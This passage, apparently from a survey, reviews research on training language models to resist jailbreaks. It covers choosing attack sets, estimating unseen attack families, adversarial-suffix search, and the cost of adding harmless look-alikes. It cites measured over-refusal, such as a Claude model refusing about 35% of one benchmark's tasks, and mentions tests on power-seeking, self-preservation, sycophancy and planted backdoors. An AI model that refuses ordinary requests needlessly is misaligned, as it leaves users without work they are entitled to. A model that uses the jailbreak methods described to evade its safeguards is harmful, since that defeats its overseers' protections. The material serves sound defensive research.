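Zhou and colleagues used ten categories of attack, including encodings, role-play, past-tense rewriting, translation into less common languages and computer-optimised suffixes. They first tested whether the attacks that most often broke Llama 3 8B were also the most useful for defending it. The rank correlation between attack success and usefulness for defence was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

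Optimised suffixes had the highest attack success rate, 62%, but came seventh in usefulness. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model and came second.

This doesn't show that successful attacks make poor training data, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model. They used in-context defence, which puts examples of an attack and a suitable refusal into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also measured usefulness one category at a time, so the correlation doesn't involve AttackSHAP scores. Success could matter more in fine-tuning on a model's mistakes, because an attack that never succeeds produces no mistakes to train on.

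The correlation of 0.215 is also imprecise, because with only ten categories the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Ranking the categories makes some small differences look large, since the best category had a usefulness score of 0.904 and the suffixes, in seventh place, had 0.846.

### Choosing a set of attacks

Zhou and colleagues again used in-context defence to test whole sets, this time with the model Ministral 3 8B. The score weighted the reduction in attack success at 80% and answering harmless requests at 20%. Without a defence, the model scored 0.196.

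| How to choose the attacks | Score with two | Score with four |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest attack success | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Most useful alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Largest loss when removed from the full set of ten | 0.645 | 0.562 |
| Greedy search | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Greedy search starts with the attack that is most useful alone, then repeatedly adds whichever attack raises the measured score most. The second attack it chose was not among the four most useful alone, but the pair scored 0.854. Pairing the first attack with the second most useful attack alone scored only 0.538. This is strong evidence of overlap among the attacks, and a good reason not to rank them individually.

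The random sets also did worse with four attacks than with two, so more variety doesn't always help, at least when all the examples have to fit into a prompt. Choosing attacks by their success worked poorly for sets of two but well for sets of four, where only the search did better. The result for four is somewhat at odds with the weak correlation, and it suggests that success is still worth considering when a developer lacks the resources to test combinations.

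The greedy method's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it chose its sets by the same score shown in the table. The comparison also omits sets chosen by AttackSHAP itself. On 90 simulated problems, where the best set was known, choosing the attacks with the highest exact Shapley values closed 61–69% of the gap between a random set and the best one. Greedy search closed 83–85% of the gap for sets of three or more attacks.

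The main obstacle to using either method in fine-tuning is the cost of training many models. Ten attacks form 1,024 possible sets, and testing each set means training a separate model. Greedy search needs at most 34 of these tests to choose four attacks. Alternatively, a developer can test a sample of sets and fit a statistical model to predict the results for the rest. In the one experiment where Zhou and colleagues changed a model's weights, using Qwen 2.5 7B, predictions based on 50 tested sets explained 78% of the variation among the others, and predictions based on 150 explained 83%. This many training runs is affordable for a small model, but for a large one it could cost far more than collecting extra attacks.

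### Which safety examples to add to ordinary data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless, and many developers who adapt an existing model want to add as few safety examples as possible. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which examples to add, selecting them by response type and harm category rather than by how difficult each prompt was for the model.

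One team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with safety examples. The safety examples came from a set of 2,483 built by Bianchi and colleagues, which is more varied than the label "safety data" implies. A classifier sorted them into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. The team added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most.

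They then combined this with balance across categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to attack-modified prompts from the SALAD-Bench benchmark. Without any safety examples, about 58% of answers were unsafe.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Balanced across harms | 49.5 | 23.4 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
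| Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only | 46.9 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Choosing examples carefully helped at every dataset size, but the number of examples mattered much more. The 150 chosen examples did about as well as 200 random ones would have, based on the results for smaller and larger random sets. At 1,000 examples, the difference between chosen and random sets was under one percentage point. Writing a refusal for one more harmful request costs very little, so careful selection is mainly useful when over-refusal, which rose with the number of safety examples, limits how many a developer can add.

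Pham and colleagues saw the same advantage when they added 50 examples to the training data of four other models. With 100 examples, the advantage held for three of them but almost vanished for Mistral.

### Estimating what a collection has missed

However varied a collection is, some attack families will be missing from it. A developer can estimate how often attacks from those families will turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take $n$ successful attacks from one source, sort them into families and count the attacks whose family appears only once. If there are $N_1$ of these, the chance that the next attack comes from an unseen family is about

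$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 60 of 10,000 successful attacks belong to families seen once, about 0.6% of future ones from the same source will be new.

Of the 10,000 attacks, 60 are the only member of their family. If we removed one attack at random, there would be a 0.6% chance that its family was missing from the other 9,999. The next attack from the same source is in the same position as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of belonging to a new family. Random variation in a count of 60 makes the plausible range for that chance roughly 0.4% to 0.8%.

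The estimate gives the share of future attacks that will come from new families, not the number of those families. That 0.6% could come from one family or from thousands. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the attacks, since narrower categories produce more families with only one attack.

The attacks must also be independent draws from the source. The made-up file of 10,000 prompts has no family that appears only once, so the formula would give zero, but only because of how the developer built the file.

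Even a correct estimate describes only the average attack from a source, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who looks for gaps will use unseen families. Someone who finds an unseen family that works can use it every time, which makes their share of attacks from unseen families 100% instead of 0.6%. Finding an unseen family doesn't take much skill, because an attacker who just kept drawing from the same source would have a $1-0.994^{1000}$, or 99.8%, chance of hitting one within 1,000 attacks. The model might still refuse if its training on other families carries over, but the attacker can easily try again.

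A developer can hire a second red team to check how much the estimate depends on its source. Suppose the new team makes 500 successful attacks, and 40 of them belong to families the first team never used. That is 8%, more than ten times the predicted 0.6%. This suggests that the next batch of training data should come from new people or new attack programs rather than from the first team.

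## Harmless look-alikes and the cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses everything responds correctly to every prompt in a collection of attacks, however varied the attacks are. The training set therefore also needs harmless requests, including some that look harmful.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no safety training separately on three sets of 2,400 examples. They took the harmful requests from the TRIDENT data. They made the look-alikes by having a language model rewrite harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, and used the same language model to check that the prompts were still harmless. The table gives averages over several tests.

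| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Swapping half of the harmful requests for look-alikes halved over-refusal and doubled the rate of unsafe answers, which was still low.

### How ordinary wording becomes a reason to refuse

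Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, a request for help faking a customer testimonial on video also includes polite wording and a mention of making a video. A model trained only on this request and a refusal can learn to associate any of these elements with refusing.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything and trained it on the harmful requests alone. Its refusal rate on the harmless remainders rose from 3.6% to 100%.

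They also trained the model on 248 of these remainders, paired with helpful answers, and compared this with training on about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. With Alpaca, the model refused 99.9% of a set of difficult look-alikes and 95.8% of school mathematics problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 59.2% and 1.0%, but its rate of harmful answers on three tests rose from 0–1.4% to 2–8%.

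The Alpaca result is suspiciously bad. Bianchi and colleagues mixed a similar number of general instructions with up to 2,000 safety examples, and their models' scores on general benchmarks didn't drop. Matched examples may therefore have a smaller advantage over a better-tuned baseline, but 248 examples still had a large effect.

### Training on a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the same problem with jailbreaks. They used two Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion weights, both of which already had safety training. Each model answered 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times, and three safety classifiers labelled every answer by majority vote. A prompt's difficulty is the share of answers labelled harmful:

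$$\mathrm{hr}(p)=\frac{\text{harmful answers to } p}{64}.$$

Gupta and colleagues dropped prompts that scored 0, because the model had nothing to correct, and prompts that scored 1, because there was no safe answer to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller. They paired each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, so nobody had to write refusals.

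They trained each model on either the hardest half of its prompts or a random half. In a second pair of runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of similarly disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, which they paired with answers in which the model had complied.

| Model and training | Attack success | Refusal of jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
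|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
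| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on attack data without look-alikes cut attack success to 1–3%. But it also raised refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of such prompts, one of which is in the table. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal by at most 10 percentage points, so the attack data caused most of the increase.

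Mixing harmless look-alikes into the training data lowered refusal of harmless requests to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, which is only a partial recovery, and raised attack success by 2–6 points. On a second collection of attacks, mixing also left the larger model with little or none of its safety gain. Those attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 2.9% after mixed training on the hardest half and 4.4% after mixed training on a random half.

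In the mixed runs, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half cut attack success on WildJailbreak by about three points, or 35–50% of what remained. Without mixing, both halves brought attack success so close to zero that the choice made little difference. The hardest half also raised the mixed models' refusal rate on the look-alikes by 11–19 points. Choosing harder prompts therefore made the models refuse more often but didn't make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

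### What a million requests would cost

Gupta and colleagues argue that the mixed models offer the better compromise. Whether they do depends on how many of a system's requests are harmful, and harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose the larger model receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Assume that all 1,000 harmful requests are jailbreaks like those in the test, that 10,000 harmless requests look like jailbreaks, and that the other 989,000 are plain. Applying the rates in the table gives these totals:

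| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | About 46,700 | – |
| Hardest half | 21 | About 324,900 | About 2,960 |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 51 | About 146,300 | About 1,560 |

A model trained without the harmless look-alikes gives 30 fewer harmful answers than one trained with them, but it refuses about 178,500 more harmless requests, or nearly 6,000 for each harmful answer prevented. At this level of traffic, each percentage point of attack success adds 10 harmful answers, while each point of over-refusal adds 9,990 refused harmless requests.

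These totals probably overstate the extra refusals. The plain prompts come from a safety dataset, and the model refused 4.5% of them even before the extra training, so it would probably refuse fewer everyday questions about cooking or homework. If training didn't change how often the model refuses plain requests, only the look-alikes would count, and the extra refusals per harmful answer prevented would be about 65 without mixing and 42 with it. The benefit is also overstated, because an attacker who is refused can try again.

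A developer might accept thousands of needless refusals to prevent one set of instructions for a weapon, but not to prevent one insult. Anthropic made this kind of choice with the separate classifiers that screen requests to its Claude models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), outside evaluators found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of one benchmark's tasks after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic later reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, but kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity that still blocks some harmless uses.

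### Which harmless examples help

A model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones. However, none of the four benchmarks was a jailbreak test, and comparing differently trained models doesn't show that a developer can make a particular model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

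Training on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic can reduce over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same politics. Training Qwen3 8B on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on manipulation requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised over-refusal from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a general test of harmless requests that look harmful.

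In a separate comparison, researchers turned harmful requests into harmless ones on the same subject and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. Refusal of new harmless requests of this kind fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The experiment covers one topic and one model, so it doesn't show how many pairs of harmful and harmless requests a developer would need for all the subjects a chatbot handles.

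Training on a small set can produce about the same average over-refusal as training on a much larger one, but more refusals of some kinds of harmless look-alike. Li and colleagues compared their 2,400 examples with all 262,000 in WildJailbreak. The Llama model gave fewer unsafe answers after training on their set, 4.4% against 10.8%, with about the same average over-refusal. But it refused 34.8% of XSTest's hand-written look-alikes, compared with only 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, a benchmark of machine-written look-alikes, it refused 10.5% after training on the small set and 48.7% after training on WildJailbreak. This may be because Li and colleagues modelled their method of writing look-alikes on the one behind FalseReject.

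Harmless requests can also be worded in many ways. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) reworded 2,000 harmless prompts to build a set of about 10,000, and found that models accept some wordings and refuse others that mean nearly the same. Such a request counts as a failure in the robust error, as does a harmful request that gets through in one disguise. A developer therefore needs varied examples of both harmless and harmful requests.

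Researchers have not settled on a ratio of harmless to harmful prompts. Gupta and colleagues and Li and colleagues used equal numbers of each, while *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes training with about five sensitive but harmless prompts for every two harmful ones.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5, trains the model to aim for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, rather than to choose between a full answer and a refusal.

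Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, a model reads the policy for the relevant kind of harm and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers, and OpenAI fine-tunes on the rest without showing the policy, so the model has to learn to apply it from memory. The examples include full answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and safer alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

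OpenAI gave two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini the same amount of safety training, one on refusals and the other on safe completions. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

For malicious requests, the safe-completion version's safe answers also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal one point and a refusal with safety advice two. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the safe-completion version. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found its answer more helpful in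 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than the refusal-trained o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

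This boundary may be easier to learn. A fireworks technician and an attacker can send identical requests, so a model that must answer one fully and refuse the other can't be right about both. A general answer without dangerous detail can suit both. A graded reward also gives the model more information about each answer than a verdict of right or wrong.

On the other hand, the model has to keep every part of an answer within the policy, which may be harder than making one decision at the start. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models dual-use requests in five wordings each. On average, models answered all five safely for 53% of the requests, all five unsafely for 21%, and some of each for 25%. General answers were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may have given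 general answers mainly to the riskier requests, so this doesn't prove that leaving out detail is useless. But GPT-5.4 often gave unsafe details even for requests it classified, when asked separately, as needing a limited answer or a refusal.

Nobody seems to have measured whether safe completion takes fewer training examples than refusal. OpenAI's controlled comparison used the same amount of safety training for both methods and didn't vary that amount, so it doesn't show how the amount of data affects either method. Its test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not from a collection of jailbreaks. A direct test would train models with each method on several amounts of data, then attack them all with the same unfamiliar jailbreaks.

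## Generating attacks during training, and what it costs in computing

Most of the training sets described so far don't change during training, so the model learns little more from them once it refuses their prompts. Adversarial training generates new attacks as the model learns. A search program looks for prompts that the current model fails to refuse, the model trains on them, and the program then attacks the updated model. The developer needs fewer prompts to begin with but more computing to run the search.

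### How the loop works

In the simplest version, the program adds a string of text to a harmful request. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x\oplus s)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x')\big]\Big\}.$$

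Here $x\oplus s$ is the harmful request $x$ with the string $s$ added, and $y_{\text{safe}}$ is a refusal. The second term covers ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y_{\text{good}}$, so that the model stays useful, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The program picks the string that makes a harmful answer most likely:

$$s=\arg\max_{s'}\ \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x\oplus s').$$

The best attack string depends on the model's weights $\theta$, so the training data change whenever the weights do. In the theory of learning from an attacker, the program would be an imperfect attack oracle, and each string that works would be a new correction.

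Searching for attack strings can take far more computation than training on them. Suppose the program takes 64 steps to find each string and tries 100 candidates at each step. Making 200 attacks then takes 200 × 64 × 100 = 1.28 million runs of the model, while one pass of training on them takes 200 runs. Doubling the number of steps would give stronger attacks without adding any new requests.

### Larger models need fewer attacks but more computing

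Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran this loop on two open families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers so that a program could check every answer. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match. For comparison, the team also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

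All three attacks added a short string to the input. One chose the string at random, and the other two improved it by search. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model classified the input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

Size alone didn't reliably make models more resistant to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

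Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the program added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, and only 1,000 new attacks, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but used more computing overall because each round required so much more.

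*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) quantified this trend by reanalysing the spam results for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Canale preregistered the analysis, publicly fixing the method before looking at the outcomes. For a model with $N$ weights, the computing needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, while the number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much computing. The two exponents differ by about one because the computing needed per example is roughly proportional to the size of the model.

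If adversarial training takes four times as much computing for a model ten times larger, it is still a smaller share of the total, because pretraining takes ten times as much. Adversarial training used about 0.3% as much computing as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% as much for the largest.

The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The training recipe also varied with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest in this analysis only five, to keep the amount of computing similar. The smaller models' attacks also strengthened more slowly from round to round, which may have inflated the computing they needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the interval for those models alone is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to resolve the uncertainty.

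The kind of attack the program searches for matters as much as the number it finds. Models trained against the strongest attack also resisted the weaker search-based one. But in Canale's results, none of the models trained only on random strings reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 10%, however much computing they had used. Moving the string also made models less robust. Howe and colleagues trained models on strings at the end of the input, then tested them with strings elsewhere. When the string came nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

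### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Attackers can buy more computing as well. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie close to straight lines, which means that

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,b}.$$

The slope $b$ was below 1 for every model size studied, so when a defender doubled the training, an attacker could keep up with less than twice as much compute. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the compute the attacker needed. The slope was even lower when the attack was new.

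As models grew, the balance of computing between attacker and defender shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most about 12 billion weights, tested with one kind of attack and one kind of defence.

The slope also doesn't show whether the developer or the attacker uses more computing in total. A developer trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search for a new string for every input. Real attackers can avoid some of that searching by reusing the strings they find. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares models by how much computing it takes to break them, found that strings optimised against one model could work on another. It also reports that a model trained with reinforcement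 learning took about 11 trillion more operations to break than a version with a similar attack success rate.

### How large a smooth model has to be

There is a theoretical reason to expect robustness to take a large model. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they call the law of robustness. It concerns models that fit their training data smoothly, so that a small change to the input changes the output only a little. Let $L$ be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions has

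$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ points, but fitting them while keeping $L$ small takes about $n\times d$ parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the formula gives about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof is a counting argument. The law assumes a data distribution on which any smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. One such function, chosen in advance, has a probability of only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of matching $n$ noisy labels. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

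The law describes how well a model can fit its training data, whereas a developer cares about robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels, $\hat R$ the model's average error on the unaltered training examples and $\rho$ the size of the largest alteration. The robust error on new data then exceeds the robust error on the training data by at least

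$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25-0.3^2=0.16$. A model that has smoothly fitted the noise in its training data looks robust on that data but is less robust on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to bound $L$ for any data distribution. Across all smooth functions, the bound grows as $n^{1/d}$, the same rate as in an earlier result that didn't consider new data. When they consider only functions with a small error, which training is likely to find, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and the size of that error.

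Neither result helps much with planning. A billion examples in 1,000 dimensions give $n^{1/d}\approx1.02$, which is hardly a constraint, and this bound doesn't involve the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's law does involve the number of parameters, but it also depends on the data having a number of dimensions, which text doesn't have.

### Correcting other faults in larger models

Canale also measured how model size affects the amount of data needed to correct four other faults. This time he trained the models himself, using the same recipe on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and counting the examples each needed to reach a fixed target. Three of the faults were giving false answers, choosing answers that favour power or self-preservation, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever view the user has stated. The fourth was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears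 only after a particular trigger, which he planted in models of up to 14 billion weights.

| Fault | Computing needed | Examples needed | Slower growth than model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial strings (spam classifiers) | $N^{0.60}$ | $N^{-0.42}$ | Yes |
| False answers | $N^{-0.05}$ | $N^{-1.05}$ | Yes |
| Risky dispositions | $N^{0.48}$ | $N^{-0.52}$ | Yes |
| Sycophancy | $N^{0.89}$ | $N^{-0.11}$ | Undecided |
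| Backdoor, trigger known | $N^{1.01}$ | About constant | Undecided |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | No estimate | Undecided |

The results in the third and fourth columns may overstate the advantage of large models. Most of that advantage came from comparing small models with medium-sized ones. Among models with at least 7 billion weights, the exponents for computing were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions, with wide intervals. Larger models also gave fewer false answers at the start, so they had less to correct. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, and he could no longer rule out growth in proportion to size. He repeated the measurements for false answers and risky dispositions on another family, Qwen3, and reached the same conclusions, although the one for dispositions depended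 on the smallest model.

None of these tests involved jailbreaks, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable models. The backdoor result is still relevant to refusal because it separates the effort of correcting a failure from the effort of finding it. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. A single planted trigger is artificial, but the result resembles those for attack families, where a few hundred examples stopped a familiar kind of attack and thousands could fail to stop an unfamiliar one. If finding failures takes most of the computing, a more efficient search could save more than a more efficient way of training.

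### Short attacks that protect against long ones

Longer strings generally make stronger attacks, but they take longer to find. A theorem by Fu and colleagues suggests that training on strings of about $\sqrt M$ word pieces is enough to protect against strings of $M$ word pieces.

They proved it for a much simpler system than a chatbot, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its input is a list of $N$ worked examples from a linear regression problem, and its job is to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker adds $M$ more worked examples and may shift each of them by a limited amount. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error against $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

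$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack, and it stays the same as long as $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$.

If attackers use strings of length $M_{\text{test}}=400$, training at length 20 makes the fraction $400^2/20^4=1$. The fraction is 16 at length 10 and one sixteenth at length 40. If attackers doubled their strings to 800, the developer would have to train at a length of about 28 instead of 20 to keep the fraction at 1.

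The theorem doesn't guarantee that training with 20 added word pieces will protect a chatbot against 400. The notation omits constants, so the right length could be several times larger or smaller. The first two terms don't shrink with longer training strings, so the error may stay large even when the attack adds nothing to it. The theorem also applies to a simplified objective that is an upper limit on the real one, assumes that training continues indefinitely, and requires the attack to be no longer than a fixed multiple of the original input. A one-sentence request followed by 400 added word pieces might not meet that last condition.

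Fu and colleagues trained five chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on attack strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same program generated the training and test strings, attack success rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the test and training strings. The correlation was above 0.7 in every model. Training on 20-token strings cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token attacks. A 400-token attack is well outside the tested range.

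The correlation supports the theorem only loosely, because attack success would also rise with $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, without the square root, if longer training strings simply gave more protection. But training on shorter strings does save time. Training the model Vicuna took 10.2 hours at length 5, 13.8 at length 20 and 20.4 at length 50. If the time kept rising linearly, length 400 would take about 100 hours.

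Longer strings gave little extra protection against attacks that don't use strings. When Fu and colleagues had another language model repeatedly rewrite the request, the attack succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training, 42% after training at length 20 and 55% after training at length 50. The success rate of requests nested inside stories fell from 76% to zero after training at length 20. Training on strings can therefore protect against some other kinds of attack, but not reliably, and making the strings longer is the wrong way to protect against the rest.

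### Attacking a model's internal activity

The search for an attack prompt is slow partly because text is made of separate tokens, so the program has to test one substitution after another. The activity inside a model consists of numbers, which a program can adjust smoothly. Latent adversarial training therefore alters this activity instead of the prompt until the model starts to comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite the alteration.

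Earlier versions mostly pushed the model towards one prewritten harmful answer, or suppressed one refusal direction, as DeepRefusal does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this keeps showing the model the same kind of failure. Their method searches for many different disturbances without using a target answer.

It starts with a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and adds them one at a time to the activity in an early layer. For each direction it records the average change in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. These changes form the columns $c_1,\dots,c_K$ of a matrix $C$, and the method adjusts the directions to maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which satisfies

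$$\|C\|_*\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|_2 .$$

The two sides are equal only if the changes are all at right angles to one another. Two changes of size 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only 1.41 if they are identical. A high value therefore requires changes that are large and different. Each column is an average over many requests, so a high value also requires each direction to have a similar effect on all of those requests.

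Chen and colleagues then trained the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones. They used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, and ran most of the work on a single graphics processor. The table shows the average harmfulness score over seven jailbreaks, where lower is safer, with over-refusal in brackets.

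| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.4 (5.6%) | 15.7 (10.0%) | 50.8 (1.2%) |
| One fixed harmful answer | 10.2 (21.5%) | 6.6 (38.4%) | 12.7 (4.7%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 8.9 (16.7%) | 7.2 (29.9%) | 12.1 (3.6%) |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 (18.1%) | 6.7 (32.3%) | 11.9 (3.9%) |
| Distribution-aware training | 8.7 (15.4%) | 6.3 (27.4%) | 10.9 (3.3%) |
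| Target-free | 4.1 (12.5%) | 4.2 (19.5%) | 5.3 (4.2%) |

The new method was the safest on average for all three models, but over-refusal still rose to roughly double or more. Much of the method's lead came from its results on one jailbreak, which disguises requests as computer code. Earlier methods barely reduced that attack's score of 22–26, while the new one cut it to 6–9. On Llama, this attack accounts for about three quarters of the lead over the next best method.

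Chen and colleagues also varied the number of directions on Qwen. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training with all 512, and much better than training with one. They conclude that variety matters more than quantity. The experiment shows that the model didn't need all 512 directions, but it didn't test 64 directions picked at random, which might have worked equally well.

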